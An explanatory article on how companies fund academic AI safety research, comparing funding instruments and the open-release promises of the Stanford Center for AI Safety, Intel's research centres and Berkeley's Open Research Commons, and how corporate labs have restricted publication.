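# Open release of AI safety research paid for by companies: what academic groups promise, who controls the money, and where openness stops

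## In what ways can a company fund academic research, and which parts of it can be open?

Universities pay for research with money from governments, charities, companies and their own budgets. In AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, some university groups get part of their money from companies with a business interest in the technology. Some of those groups promise to publish every result and to release their software for anyone to use. This promise addresses the worry that a company might suppress a finding it dislikes or keep a useful one for itself. How well it does so depends on the company's funding terms and on what the group releases.

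### How much university research companies pay for

Companies fund a small share of university research in the United States. They supplied $6.4 billion, or 5.4%, of the $117.7 billion that American universities spent on research and development in fiscal year 2024. The federal government supplied 55% and the universities themselves about 26%. These figures and those below come from *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026), the annual summary from the federal National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). The business share stayed between 5.4% and 6.1% from 2014 to 2024 and was lowest in 2024. In computer and information sciences, the field that includes most AI research, companies supplied $188 million of $3,956 million, or 4.8%. About half of all the business money went to the health sciences.

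Some corporate money is missing from this count. In NCSES's *Higher Education Research and Development Survey*, the source of the figures, universities enter only funds from for-profit organisations under "business". They enter money from a company's nonprofit foundation under nonprofits, a gift that the donor earmarked for research under "all other sources", and an unrestricted gift under the university's own funds. Counting every dollar in the nonprofit and "other" rows as corporate would bring the share to about 14%, which is far too high. The survey also counts only what universities spend, so it would probably miss free computing time from a cloud company, which can matter a good deal to an AI group.

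Individual universities differ from the average. According to UT News' *UT Holds No. 1 Ranking for Research Funded by National Science Foundation* (2026), the University of Texas at Austin spent $110 million from companies in fiscal year 2025, about 8% of its $1.37 billion in research spending, and ranked 14th in the country for industry money. Individual laboratories vary more widely, and companies can fund anywhere from none to all of a laboratory's budget.

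Spanish companies funded at most about 13% of university research in 2025, and presumably less. Infobae's *El gasto en I+D interna aumentó un 5,8% en 2025* (2026), a news report on the national statistics institute's final figures, names public administration as the main funder of university research but gives no percentage for business, so the ceiling has to be calculated from other figures. Companies financed 50.6% of all Spanish research and development, but about 47 of those 50.6 points went to research inside companies. That left a little over 3% of national spending for everyone else. Universities carried out 25.1% of the country's research, and the 13% ceiling assumes that they received all of the remainder.

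### Gifts, contracts and memberships

A gift is money given without a work plan, a promised output or any rights in the results. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) is a private American funder of biomedical research whose scientists mostly work in university laboratories, and companies need its approval to fund those laboratories. HHMI's *Company Funding Arrangements* sets four conditions for a gift with no strings attached. The company may get no interest in any invention, no preferential access to the university's licensing process, no right to use the project for promotion, and no results that the laboratory head has not already disclosed to the wider scientific community. Seminars and informal scientific discussions count as disclosure, so a donor can hear of a finding well before a paper exists, provided that other scientists have heard of it too. HHMI applies the same rules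 to a company's nonprofit affiliate as to the company itself, so it treats the affiliate's funding as company money, whereas the federal survey counts it as nonprofit money.

A sponsored research agreement is a contract for a defined project, with a budget and a work plan. A company can pay under either of two types of agreement that NCSES distinguishes. Under a contract, the sponsor specifies the deliverables (the outputs it is owed) and gains rights to the results. Under a grant or similar agreement, the university owes only periodic reports.

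HHMI's conditions for such agreements illustrate how far a research institution can limit a sponsor. The money must go to one specific project, and the results must be publishable on terms that the laboratory head and the university accept. The company may obtain, for example, an option to negotiate a licence to inventions from the project, but it may not become their sole owner or claim new work outside the project. HHMI also refuses a company's money if the laboratory head consults for that company or owns more than 5% of it. HHMI has no separate rule on whether the sponsor may read a manuscript before submission, so the parties settle that in each contract.

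In an industrial affiliates program, several companies pay membership fees to support a group's research. In many programs the university pools the fees, so no company's money is tied to a particular project. The research is usually pre-competitive, meaning that rival companies are willing to fund it together because none of them expects to own the result. Stanford University has had rules for these programs since 1982. The current version, *Establishment of Industrial Affiliates and Related Membership-Supported Programs* (2019), requires at least two corporate members and two active faculty members. A program has no set budget or work plan and does not have to give members specific research reports, and no member may have special rights to intellectual property. Companies may suggest research, but the faculty choose the topics and direct the work. Results must go to members and non-members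 alike, "in an open and timely manner", and a program that gives members results through a password portal must also give the public access. Members get annual research reviews, newsletters and recruiting events. The Stanford Center for AI Safety, whose terms are covered in the next section, runs its corporate membership under these rules.

At other universities the same label can mean much less openness. The *Corporate Affiliate Programs Guide* from UIDP, an association of universities and companies that work together on research, describes a range of programs. The simple ones run on gifts and offer no exclusive benefits, while the large research programs have several tiers of membership, and their members may read research before publication. Members often receive a non-exclusive commercial licence to new inventions, and in some programs, such as CyLab at Carnegie Mellon University, a company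 can direct part of its fee towards research that interests both it and the other members.

The table gives the usual terms. Individual agreements depart from them, most of all in the middle column.

| | Gift | Sponsored research agreement | Industrial affiliates program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work plan | None | Yes, with a budget | None for the sponsor; the group plans its own work |
| Deliverables | None | Often specific outputs; sometimes only periodic reports | No contracted outputs; members attend reviews and recruiting events |
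| Rights in inventions | None | Negotiable; often an option to license | None in strict programs; often a non-exclusive licence in others |
| Review of papers before release | None | Depends on the contract; common | None in strict programs; early access in some others |
| Who directs the work | The researchers | The researchers, within a plan agreed with the company | The faculty, with suggestions from members |

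One company can use all three instruments at the same university. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology has run a large membership scheme, the Industrial Liaison Program, since 1948. According to UIDP, its members account for about 40% of the institute's corporate gifts and single-sponsor research spending. UIDP also recommends that companies use affiliates programs for exploratory work before they commit to a contract of their own. A group's promise about its membership program therefore may not cover anything beyond the membership money, and the same professor could hold a contract with the same company on quite different terms. Stanford asks each program to identify, on its yearly application for approval, any participating faculty who consult for a member company, own its stock or have some other tie to it, but the rules do not require the program to put that information on its website.

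### What can be open or closed

Calling a research project "open" is vague unless one specifies which parts are open. The paper is the written account of the method and findings. The code is the software that ran the experiments, and the data are the material that the researchers collected or used for training. AI research often produces a trained model as well, which consists of the numerical weights that result from training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without repeating the training, which may have been expensive. The test set is the questions and answers that researchers use to measure a model's performance. They sometimes withhold the answers because a developer who trains a model on them will get a high score that doesn't reflect the model's ability.

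Any of these can be released without the others, and "available" can mean different things for each. HHMI expects the data and software that are integral to a publication to be available on request to scientists at nonprofit institutions, so a university biologist can request them but a journalist or a rival company can't. Stanford's affiliates policy says results must reach the general public, but it doesn't define "results", so each program has to decide for itself whether code and weights count.

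The funding agreement and the sponsor's name can also be open. Stanford requires every affiliates program to keep a public website that lists its members and the cost of membership. A university office must approve any membership agreement, but the website need not show it. HHMI requires the head of a laboratory to confirm that everyone who works there, including students and technicians, knows the terms of a company contract on matters such as confidentiality and publication, but it does not require the contract to be public. A reader who knows the sponsor's name but hasn't seen the agreement can suspect a conflict of interest, but can't find out whether the company had the right to read the paper before publication.

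### What an open-source licence does

Copyright covers software from the moment someone writes it, so other people need permission to copy or change it. With an open-source licence, the owner gives that permission in advance to anyone who obtains the code. Permissive licences such as MIT and BSD let a user build the code into a commercial product and keep the changes secret, as long as the copyright notice and the licence text stay with it.

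A permissive licence sets out what people may do with code once they have a copy, but it doesn't oblige the owner to give them one. A group can put the MIT licence on code it never shares, or publish an early version and keep the later ones private. The licence doesn't set a release date either. A program could give its members the code in January and release it to the public under the same licence in July. UIDP lists early access agreements and open-source policies among the ways an affiliates program can handle intellectual property, and a program could have both. The group's terms therefore have to state separately whether and when the public will get the code.

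### An invented example

Suppose a university group studies whether chatbots give dangerous advice about drug doses. A company that sells software to pharmacies pays for the work under a sponsored research agreement and supplies 40,000 real conversations with customers. The group uses these conversations to train a classifier, a model that flags risky answers. The group also writes 600 test questions, and pharmacists supply the correct answers.

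The group posts the paper where anyone can read it and thanks the company by name. It releases the program that computes the scores under the MIT licence, but not the program that trained the classifier, because that program relies on the company's internal software. The group keeps the conversations private because they contain details about patients, and the classifier private because the company has an option to license it. It publishes the 600 questions but not the answers, and outsiders who want a score send in their chatbot's replies. The agreement stays in the university's files.

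The group could truthfully call this open research, because it has put a free paper and licensed code on a public website. Outsiders can read the claims and test another chatbot on the same questions, but they can't retrain the classifier, check whether the 40,000 conversations were typical, or learn whether the company asked for changes to the paper. The classifier and the training program are closed for commercial reasons. The conversations would stay closed whoever paid for the research, to protect patients' privacy, and the answers have to stay secret for the test to keep working.

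Under Stanford's affiliates rules, the company could have no option on the classifier, and the group would have to share its findings with the public in the same way as with members. Stanford also considers a confidentiality agreement with a member inappropriate if the secret data are so central that a researcher without access could not participate fully in the intellectually significant parts of the project. Nearly all of this project depends on the conversations, so the group would probably have to find other data. An unconditional gift would also remove the company's option, but a donor with no claim on the results can't insist on their release. Whether the classifier was released would then depend on the researchers and their university's rules.

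## What do academic AI safety groups with corporate members promise to release?

The Stanford Center for AI Safety promises that any software it releases will be open source, and that the public will get the same research results as the companies whose fees pay for them. Its only promise to release all the code its researchers write is one sentence on its website, and it sets no deadline for any release.

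The Stanford Center for AI Safety is part of Stanford's School of Engineering. Three professors direct it, and more than 16 other faculty members take part. Their subjects include mathematical proofs that a neural network behaves as intended, the failures of large language models, and the safety of self-driving cars and aircraft. The Center's *Executive Overview* (2026), a brochure for prospective members, names Torc Robotics, Accenture and NRI as its three corporate members. It separately lists Ford, Siemens, IBM, some charitable funders and two federal agencies as additional sponsors. Part of the Center's promise covers only members' money, not money from these sponsors.

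### Three versions of the promise

In the 2024 edition of its membership document, the Stanford Center for AI Safety told companies that its researchers would use and develop open-source software, and that "it is the intention of all Center researchers" to release any software "under an open source model, such as MIT and BSD". Because this is an intention rather than a commitment, a company could hardly accuse the Center of breaking a promise if a researcher released software for non-commercial use only, even though that would depart from the stated plan.

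The Center took this cautious wording from the university. Stanford University's *Industrial Affiliates Program Form for New Applications, Major Revisions and Annual Renewals* (2015) contains nearly the same sentence, with a blank for the program's name, and programs that planned open-source releases had to use it. An undated edition of the Stanford Center for AI Safety document is even closer to the form, since both give BSD as the only example of a licence. That edition is probably older than the 2024 one, because it lists four professors instead of fifteen. The word "intention" is therefore poor evidence of how committed the Center's own researchers were.

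The February 2026 brochure no longer includes that word. It says that "any software released will be released under an open-source model" and that all results from member funding will be shared with every member and the general public. The promise about results is not entirely new, since the 2024 document already placed the Center under the university's policies on openness and the broad sharing of results. Stanford also requires each affiliates program to put a very similar statement on its website about any money that members give on top of their fees.

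The sentence about software did become firmer, but it no longer names MIT and BSD as example licences. Those two are permissive, whereas the GNU General Public License, which is also open source, requires anyone who distributes a changed version to share its source code. The Center could now use the GNU licence and still keep its promise, which might disappoint a member that wanted to build the code into a product.

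Individual changes in the brochure's wording may mean little, because nobody seems to have checked the text line by line. It is dated 5 February 2026 but announces a September 2025 meeting as the next annual event.

The broadest wording is on the Stanford Center for AI Safety's undated web page for companies, *Industry Affiliates Program*: "All Center for AI Safety research and software is released under open source models." Here "models" means ways of releasing work. The sentence covers all software, regardless of who paid for it or whether the researcher wanted to share it. Taken literally, it means that every script and abandoned experiment is already public, which is hard to believe of a group with more than 30 graduate students. It appears under the heading "Open Research Philosophy", and the next sentence returns to the narrower claim about results from member funding. It is probably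 best read as a loose description of the Center's attitude. Still, a journalist or company that quoted only the website would credit the Center with a much larger promise than the brochure makes.

The table sets the three versions beside the university's policy for affiliates programs.

| Text | Software | Other results | Code that nobody releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Center, membership document, 2024 | Open source if released, as an intention | Under the university's openness policies | Not covered |
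| Stanford Center, brochure, 2026 | Open source if released | Results from member funding go to members and the public | Not covered |
| Stanford Center, website, undated | All released as open source | All research released | Covered, if the sentence is literal |
| Stanford, affiliates policy, 2019 | No licence required | Members and non-members get results alike, "in an open and timely manner" | Covered only if code counts as a result |

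### What the wording leaves open

Suppose a doctoral student paid from members' fees at the Center writes a program that searches for road scenes where a self-driving system makes a mistake. She tests it on 2,000 recorded scenes, trains a model that generates new ones, and describes the work in a paper.

The 2026 wording requires the Center to share her findings with the public, but not her program. The phrase "any software released" applies only once someone has decided to release something, so she can keep the program on her own computer indefinitely. Other researchers who read the paper then can't use the program to check whether the search works as well as she claims. If she does release it, the open-source licence prevents her from restricting it to members or academic users.

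None of the three versions mentions data, so the 2,000 scenes could stay private. A company's membership should rarely be the reason, because Stanford University's *Industrial Affiliate Programs FAQs* tell faculty and companies that members should not share confidential information with a program. The scenes therefore shouldn't include a member's secret recordings. But they might come from a hospital, a government agency or a company under a separate contract, and then the Center might have no right to publish them. Stanford University's *Guidelines* for affiliates programs do require public access to "research results and resources". A dataset could well count as a resource, but the university doesn't define the word, and the formal policy mentions only "results".

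The trained model is harder to classify. A computer loads and runs its weights, so they could count as software, and the open-source promise would then apply once the researcher released them. They could also count as a research result, which the Center would have to share if member money had paid for it. The Center doesn't say whether weights are either. This omission matters little to researchers who check networks that other people have built, but it matters more to those who train language models to find faults in other language models, because the weights may be the most useful thing they produce.

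The promise about results also depends on who paid. The 2026 sentence would not apply if a federal agency or a non-member company had funded the student, although other rules on publication might. Contracts can also affect the software. Stanford University's *For Companies*, a page for potential members, explains that the sponsor of a separate research contract typically receives first rights to license the resulting inventions or software. A Center professor could sign such a contract, and the company might then license the program on commercial terms. The website's sentence would then be false, but the brochure's would arguably still be true, since a private licence to one company isn't a release in the ordinary sense.

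It is also unclear which research belongs to the Center. Its faculty affiliates run their own laboratories, and some have positions elsewhere. Marco Pavone, who works on the safety of autonomous vehicles, is also a Distinguished Research Scientist at the chip company Nvidia. The code he writes for Nvidia presumably does not belong to the Center, but the Center's terms include no rule for separating his work in the two jobs.

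### What the university's rules add

Stanford has more than 70 affiliates programs, all under the same rules, according to its *Industrial Affiliate Programs*. The rules deal mainly with unequal access. Professors who give a talk at a member's offices must give the same talk to all members and share it with the public, along with any data and results from the visit. A company that pays extra to support a particular area of research does not get the results before others do.

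Equal access doesn't guarantee prompt access. A group that kept a finding to itself for two years and then told everyone on the same day would have treated members and non-members alike. The only objection would be that two years isn't "timely", and Stanford doesn't define that word in days or months. When a program applies for its yearly approval, the university asks it to describe when and how it will make results available to members and to others, so the Center has probably given the university some kind of timetable. The policy doesn't require a program to publish its timetable, so an outsider who suspects a delay has no date to check against.

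Yearly approval gives Stanford some power over its programs. A program that misses the February renewal deadline can't deposit membership fees until Stanford's Industrial Contracts Office approves it. Stanford has no similar automatic penalty for releasing results late or not at all. The office could presumably refuse to renew a program that kept its findings secret, but only if it knew about them.

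The rule that membership carries no rights in inventions is compatible with an open-source release. The licence gives members and their competitors the same right to use the Center's open-source code. They also receive the research "as is", without any warranty.

Stanford insists on public results but treats a written promise of open-source software as an exception. Under the Stanford University guidelines, a program may put open-source conditions in its membership agreement or on its website only if they suit the program's goals and the school's dean and the contracts office have approved them. Approved programs must use the university's own wording, so a change in that wording could explain why "intention" disappeared from the Center's terms.

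The guidelines don't give a reason for the exception, but the most likely one is that a blanket promise could conflict with other agreements. Professors often fund one piece of software from several sources, and one of those funders may have an option to license it. The university may also want to be able to sell a licence.

The restriction is on promising open-source release in advance, so researchers may still release code they haven't promised. Under a policy text from Stanford University (2007), individuals were free to place their inventions in the public domain unless some other requirement prevented it. If that still holds, a professor with no conflicting contract can publish code from a program that has never mentioned open source to its members. The lack of an open-source clause at another Stanford program would then be very weak evidence about what its researchers share.

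It is also unclear whether the Center's promise is part of a contract. Every member company must sign a membership agreement, and the university wants the same terms for all members of a program. Stanford University's *Documents* page lists the template agreements, but only people at Stanford can access them, so outsiders can't check whether the sentence on software appears in the agreement or only in the brochure. A company could enforce a term in a signed agreement, but a sentence in a brochure for "prospective industry partners" would probably be much harder to enforce. Members of the public haven't signed anything, so they are in a weak position to enforce the promise either way.

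Universities can publish their membership agreements. UC Santa Cruz has posted the one that members sign when they join its research centre on open-source software, for $100,000 a year. Companies, government agencies and the university support the centre. It doesn't specialise in AI safety, but an AI safety group's membership terms would be no more sensitive.

### A stricter promise at Intel's research centres

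Some company-funded research centres have made a stronger commitment than the Stanford Center. In 2011 the chip maker Intel started Science and Technology Centers at Stanford, the University of California, Berkeley, and Carnegie Mellon University. Their intellectual property policy, quoted in Campus Technology's *Industry-Funded Software Research Goes Open Source* (2012), committed them to releasing "all significant software developed in the course of conducting research" under an open-source licence. The comparison with AI safety groups is indirect, because these centres did general computing research and had a single corporate sponsor.

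The difference is the word "developed". Intel's policy would have required the student with the road scenes to make her program public once she had written it, if it was significant. At the Stanford Center, she has no obligation to the public until she chooses to release it. But under Intel's policy, someone had to decide which software was significant, and Intel called the terms its "preferred" policy, which allowed a centre to depart from them.

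Intel's policy also dealt with patents, which the Stanford Center's three texts never mention. Researchers from Intel and the universities were to file no patents and to publish anything they could have patented. Stanford's rules for affiliates programs don't stop the university from patenting an invention, and a patent can cover the method a program uses even when the code is free. The modified BSD licence doesn't mention patents, so a cautious company that downloaded the code might still ask its lawyers whether Stanford had a claim on the technique.

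### Two tools from the Center's faculty

Marabou is probably the clearest case of the Center's promise in practice. Clark Barrett, one of the Center's directors, helped develop this program for checking neural networks with colleagues at Stanford, the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and other institutions. A user gives Marabou a trained network and a property the network should have. Marabou turns both into a set of mathematical constraints and searches for an input that would violate the property. It may find one, which gives the user a concrete example of a failure, or prove that none exists, which ordinary testing can't do because no one can try every input.

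*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes several uses of Marabou. In one, researchers checked whether users of Decima, a neural network that schedules jobs on a shared computer cluster, could get a job done sooner by misstating the resources it needed. They proved that this was impossible for the vast majority of the job profiles they examined, but found some cases in which it worked. In another project, researchers used Marabou to find infinite loops in the navigation system of a real robot.

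Anyone can download the tool's source code from the NeuralNetworkVerification/Marabou repository on the code-sharing site GitHub, or install the tool from the Python Package Index, the standard public collection of Python software. Wu and colleagues put the material for their paper, including the scripts for several of the applications, in the public archive Zenodo, so that a later change to the repository won't remove it.

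Marabou is released under the modified BSD licence, which fits both the 2024 and the 2026 wording. Its licence file, *COPYING*, lists the authors, the contributors and their institutions as copyright holders. Users must keep the copyright notice, as is usual, and may not use the contributors' names to promote a product without permission. Member companies and their competitors get the program on the same terms.

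Marabou's code is open, but some of its optional functions depend on closed software. Several of its methods for narrowing the range of a network's possible outputs need an outside solver, and the only one Marabou supports is Gurobi, a commercial product. Marabou doesn't use Gurobi by default. Wu and colleagues didn't use it either when they compared the new version with an early one on 745 problems, so another laboratory could repeat that comparison without a Gurobi licence. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 of the problems, and its median peak memory use was 57 megabytes, compared with 604 for the early one.

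Marabou also shows how much of the Center's openness comes from habit. Its developers put the first version under the same BSD licence in 2019, long before the Center replaced "intention" with "will". Academic researchers who write verification tools have their own reasons to share them, because shared tools are used and cited by other groups and entered in competitions. Marabou might therefore have been released openly even without the promise to members.

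The money for Marabou can be traced to the Center, but not to any particular member. In their acknowledgements, Wu and colleagues say the work of five Stanford authors was supported by two science foundations, a numbered project with Ford, the Stanford Center for AI Safety and another Stanford institute. The project number identifies Ford's contribution, but the Center lists Ford as an additional sponsor, not a member. Wu and colleagues give no amount or source for the Center's own contribution, which could have come from membership fees, charitable donations or both. One of the five authors also worked at NRI Secure, and the Center has a member called NRI, but neither document connects the two.

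The other example comes from the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory (SISL), led by Mykel Kochenderfer, another of the Center's directors. The laboratory develops adaptive stress testing, a method that searches for an autonomous system's worst-case behaviour instead of waiting for it to turn up in random trials. SISL's *Adaptive Stress Testing Toolbox* (2020) made software for the method available under the MIT licence. Its *ASTRA-RL Toolbox* (2025) applies the same idea to language models. Researchers can use it to improve a model that tests other models through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

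ASTRA-RL also has the MIT licence, and its code is in the GitHub repository sisl/astra-rl, which the laboratory created in April 2025. The toolbox contains the software for training a testing model. The Center's terms leave open whether a model that someone at Stanford trained with it would also have to be released.

The description that accompanies the ASTRA-RL code covers installation and testing but lists no funder. Users can't tell from the repository whether a member company, a government agency or nobody outside Stanford paid for the work. A research paper about the tool might include that information, but the code's licence doesn't require funding to be disclosed, and the Center doesn't promise to label software that members have funded.

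Both tools meet the narrow promise, since their authors released them under open-source licences. A search for published tools can't confirm the website's claim that all of the Center's software is public, because the search would miss unpublished ones. Testing that claim would mean looking for the code behind each of the Center's papers. The promise about members' money is even harder to check, because an outsider would need to know which projects the fees had supported, and Stanford doesn't require the Center to publish that information.

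## Why do companies pay for results that their competitors also get?

A company can read the Stanford Center for AI Safety's papers and use the code it releases without joining. The membership fee mostly buys things that a university can offer only to some companies, such as contact with students before they look for jobs. Companies that fund computing research have also had reason to prefer open results because they avoid negotiations over who will own the inventions.

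### What members get for their money

The Stanford Center for AI Safety has three membership levels, and members at every level get the same research results as the public. For $50,000 a year, a company gets invitations to talks and the annual summit, a discount on some courses and its logo on display. For $150,000, it also gets access to students for recruiting, arranged meetings with faculty once a year and "engagement" with one research theme. The $300,000 level adds a second theme, more meetings and support for a named scholar or piece of research. Companies at the two higher levels can send an employee to the Center as a visiting scholar for another $75,000.

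Recruiting is probably the easiest of these benefits to value. A company that has watched a doctoral student present her work at several research reviews can judge her better than one that first meets her at an interview. A visiting scholar from the company also hears about failed experiments and ideas that nobody has written up yet. A competitor would need its own person in the building to learn these things, even if nobody keeps them secret.

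Members can also say which problems they want researchers to study. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) runs a separate membership program. In its 2025 offer to companies, the institute describes projects "aligned with their biggest R&D challenges" and pairs doctoral students with mentors from member companies. Companies that paid $250,000 a year to Stanford's Natural Gas Initiative had a permanent seat on a board that helped set research priorities, according to The Stanford Daily's *Inside the program that partners Stanford labs with private companies* (2019).

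Some universities also sell a head start. The *Affiliates* page of UC Santa Cruz's GenAI Center lists "early access to select research results" among its benefits, along with 5 to more than 50 hours of faculty consultation a year, depending on the membership level. A member could be using a result for some time before its competitors hear of it, even if the center later makes everything public. Stanford's rules don't allow such early access.

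Reputation is presumably a good part of why companies pay the $50,000 fee at the Stanford Center, since that level includes no recruiting and no research theme. A company that sells AI products may want customers and regulators to see that it supports safety research.

Companies can also gain from their competitors' use of free software. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 study, examines companies that handed control of their own AI software projects to a wider community. Their motives included attracting outside contributors, lowering development costs and influencing industry standards. Individual developers inside the companies often championed the idea, so not every decision began as a business strategy.

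The saving on negotiation can be large. Bergemann, Ghili and Mekel-Bobrov (2026), in *Position*, describe a university team that wanted to train an AI negotiator on millions of real bargaining transcripts from an online marketplace. The work stalled for months while lawyers exchanged dozens of drafts. In its first draft, the company claimed all results, software and methods from the project, including the ideas the academics needed to publish. Disputes like this often concern inventions that never appear. Melba Kurman, a consultant on university technology transfer, reports in Disruptor League's *Intel to Universities* (2011) that only 3% of industry-sponsored projects produce a patent, citing the professional association of university research administrators.

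### The Open Collaboration Principles of 2005

Computing companies tried to eliminate these negotiations long before academic groups specialised in AI safety. On 19 December 2005, Cisco, HP, IBM and Intel announced shared terms with seven American universities, including Stanford and Berkeley, as Slaw's *Open Source, Collaboration and Getting Beyond the IP Innovation Roadblocks* (2005) reported that day. IBM and the Ewing Marion Kauffman Foundation, a private charity, sponsored the effort. The Computing Research Association's *Industrial-Academic Agreement on Open Collaboration* (2006) explains that computing products reach the market so quickly that a long negotiation can kill a project researchers on both sides want.

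Kauffman Foundation and IBM's *Open Collaboration Principles* lets anyone, explicitly including competitors, use what a joint project produces without paying royalties or fees. This covers use in open-source software, in industry standards, in making different programs work together, and for any other purpose the partners agree on. Owners keep their inventions and may charge for other uses, so a company might still have to buy a licence to put a patented method from the project into an unrelated closed product.

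The principles also cover patents that a partner already owns. Suppose IBM and a university write a program that compresses medical images, and IBM holds an older patent on a step the program needs. IBM would have to let the public use that patent in the program free of charge, as far as it legally could. It could still charge for other uses of the patent. If IBM's researchers knew that another owner would refuse permission, they would have to tell the university, but they wouldn't have to search all of IBM's patents.

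Under another rule, someone who takes the free software and then brings a patent claim against others for using it can lose their own right to use it. Without this rule, a competitor could take the software for free and then demand money from everyone else who ran it. The rule can't take away the rights of a company or university that contributed to the project.

These terms were optional, and the partners could still sign ordinary contracts for other projects. According to CRA, they started with an open-source template because it was perhaps the easiest to agree on. IBM put the principles into practice a year later, when its *Top Universities Continue Software Intellectual Property Reform* (2006) announced projects with seven universities, including one with Rutgers and Berkeley on finding software defects and another with Columbia and Georgia Tech on tools to help doctors make decisions.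 Stuart Feldman, an IBM research executive, said that faculty and students could now work without worrying about who managed the intellectual property.

### Intel's university centres of 2011

Intel paid for open research on a larger scale. In January 2011 it announced a plan to spend $100 million on its Science and Technology Centers. The first four worked on visual computing, computer security, cloud computing and embedded technology, according to eWeek's *Intel Invests $30 Million in Cloud, Embedded Research Centers*. Intel planned to give each center $2.5 million a year for five years. Campus Technology reported that this was enough to support 10 to 15 faculty members and up to 30 students.

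Matt Hancock, who ran the program office, told Kurman that Intel wanted a better flow of ideas from universities, good recruits and a change in how researchers around the world thought about cloud computing. Intel could hardly have achieved that last goal with secret results. Hancock expected any effect on products to take seven to ten years. He also argued that openness would make it easier for other sponsors to join the centres, as Intel hoped they would, because under closed terms each new sponsor would have needed an agreement about inventions.

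Intel was more involved in the research than a typical affiliate is. Three Intel researchers, whom Kurman describes as technology scouts, worked at each host university. Each centre had one leader from Intel and one from the faculty, who jointly owned the research agenda, according to *Intel Labs’ Open Collaborative Research Model*, a set of slides by Ramming, the director of Intel's university collaboration office.

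Ramming's slides also narrow Intel's promise to release "all significant software". Researchers had to release code, under a BSD, MIT, Apache or similar licence, only if their research proposal had declared it a deliverable. The Stanford student in the earlier example would have had to publish her program for finding dangerous road scenes only if the proposal listed it, but the ban on patents would have applied either way.

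Intel could give up patents on university research because one more patent would have made little difference to it. A single chip product uses thousands of patented inventions, and chip companies license their patents to one another. In Ramming's words, Intel was "competing on implementation, not IP". Better free software for graphics or cloud computing might also have given people a reason to buy faster chips, although Hancock didn't mention this among Intel's goals.

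### The Berkeley Open Research Commons of 2019

The Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research laboratory (BAIR) brought this kind of arrangement to modern AI in 2019 with its Open Research Commons, whose first partners were Amazon, Facebook, Google, Samsung and the chip company Wave Computing. Facebook AI (2019) described an agreement under which everyone expected researchers to publish all their work and open-source the code. "Expected" is weaker than "required", as is "intention" in the Stanford Center's older membership document.

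Facebook planned up to eight joint projects a year for five years, each with a Berkeley student, a Berkeley professor and a Facebook researcher. Jitendra Malik, who announced the partnership, was a research director at Facebook and a founding director of BAIR. He said students would gain computing resources and "interesting problems with special kinds of data", which universities often can't supply themselves. Facebook got to work closely with students it might later hire, on projects that its own scientific committee was responsible for identifying.

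Wave Computing described the terms somewhat differently. According to Fierce Electronics' *Partners Accelerate Deep Artificial Intelligence Research*, Berkeley and its commercial partners jointly own the outcomes and intellectual property of all projects. This and Facebook's account could both be true if the papers and code were public and only the partners shared any patents. Members would still have a right that outsiders lacked, which the Stanford Center's rules forbid. Both accounts come from company announcements, so we would need the agreement itself to settle the question.

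More companies joined later. Microsoft Research, which calls itself a partner of the Commons, supports doctoral students on joint projects and gives them computing time on its Azure cloud. Clarifai (2024), an AI software company, announced its membership in November 2024 and named access to Berkeley's researchers as a main benefit. Neither company says whether the 2019 terms on publication and inventions still apply.

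### Why software is easier to give away than a drug

A drug company spends years and a great deal of money getting a medicine approved. A competitor that could copy the finished drug would avoid most of that cost, so the company wants a patent, or an exclusive licence to a university's patent, before it starts. Releasing the molecule openly at the beginning could leave nobody willing to pay for the trials. Some drug companies do fund public-domain results, but usually well before there is a product to protect.

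Kurman argues that software is different because much of its value comes from using it well. A company that downloads a free program still needs engineers, customers and machines to make money from it. Software patents are also hard to enforce, and the technology may be outdated before a court rules. She thinks open release suits research that broadens a whole industry's knowledge, and expects companies to keep paying for closed work when they want a product tested or improved.

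Bergemann and colleagues apply similar reasoning to machine learning. They propose a standard contract that makes methods, training code and untrained models public, while the company keeps any model trained on its private data. If a university team further trained a public language model on a bank's customer messages, the original model would stay public and the new version would belong to the bank. The academics could use the new version to get results for their paper, but couldn't distribute it. Bergemann and colleagues think a method gives a competitor no advantage without the data and computing power. They point out that Google published the design of its PaLM language model but kept the trained weights.

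But weak patents can also be a reason for secrecy. A drug company can publish a discovery because the patent stops others from selling it. An AI company that publishes a better training method may have no such protection, Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas explains in the Chinese news report *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026). Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Google patented parts of it, but another researcher quoted in the report says that nobody paid Google for it. So a software sponsor loses little from open release if its profits come from chips, customer data or services, but it can lose a lot if its lead depends on the method itself.

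Some AI companies have agreed to share patents. In April 2026 Anthropic, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and the drug company Genentech were the founding board members of a group that licenses patents on large general-purpose models, according to the Shared AI License Foundation (2026). This resembles the chip makers' practice of licensing patents to one another. The group's licenses don't give anyone a competitor's trained models, data or unpublished methods.

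### What happens when companies stop publishing

When the Berkeley Commons began, its corporate partners were still publishing much of their own research. For about a decade, large technology companies had attracted academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing, and universities got the results back. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* described this exchange in February 2024, when it was already breaking down. After the release of ChatGPT, leading companies began asking employees to keep their advances secret.

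Google DeepMind tightened its rules on publishing research in 2025. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) relays a Financial Times report, based on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that stricter vetting had made it harder to publish. The company also introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One DeepMind researcher, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), couldn't imagine the company publishing the transformer work now. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

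The embargo weakens the case for the contract that Bergemann and colleagues propose. They cite companies' habit of publishing methods as evidence that methods are safe to share, but their examples predate the embargo, under which DeepMind delayed papers as well as keeping weights private. Their split probably still works for a company whose main asset is customer data, but a company that competes on how it trains models might refuse it.

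The change reached FAIR, the long-established basic AI research laboratory of Meta, Facebook's parent company. *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* (Huang and Weinberg, 2025) reported that FAIR's researchers had to go through an extra review before publication. Meta denied that it had stopped anyone from publishing, according to heise's *FAIR*. In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division (Fortune, 2025). If a Berkeley student writes a paper with a Meta researcher, Meta's review could delay the student's work, even though the Commons expects publication.

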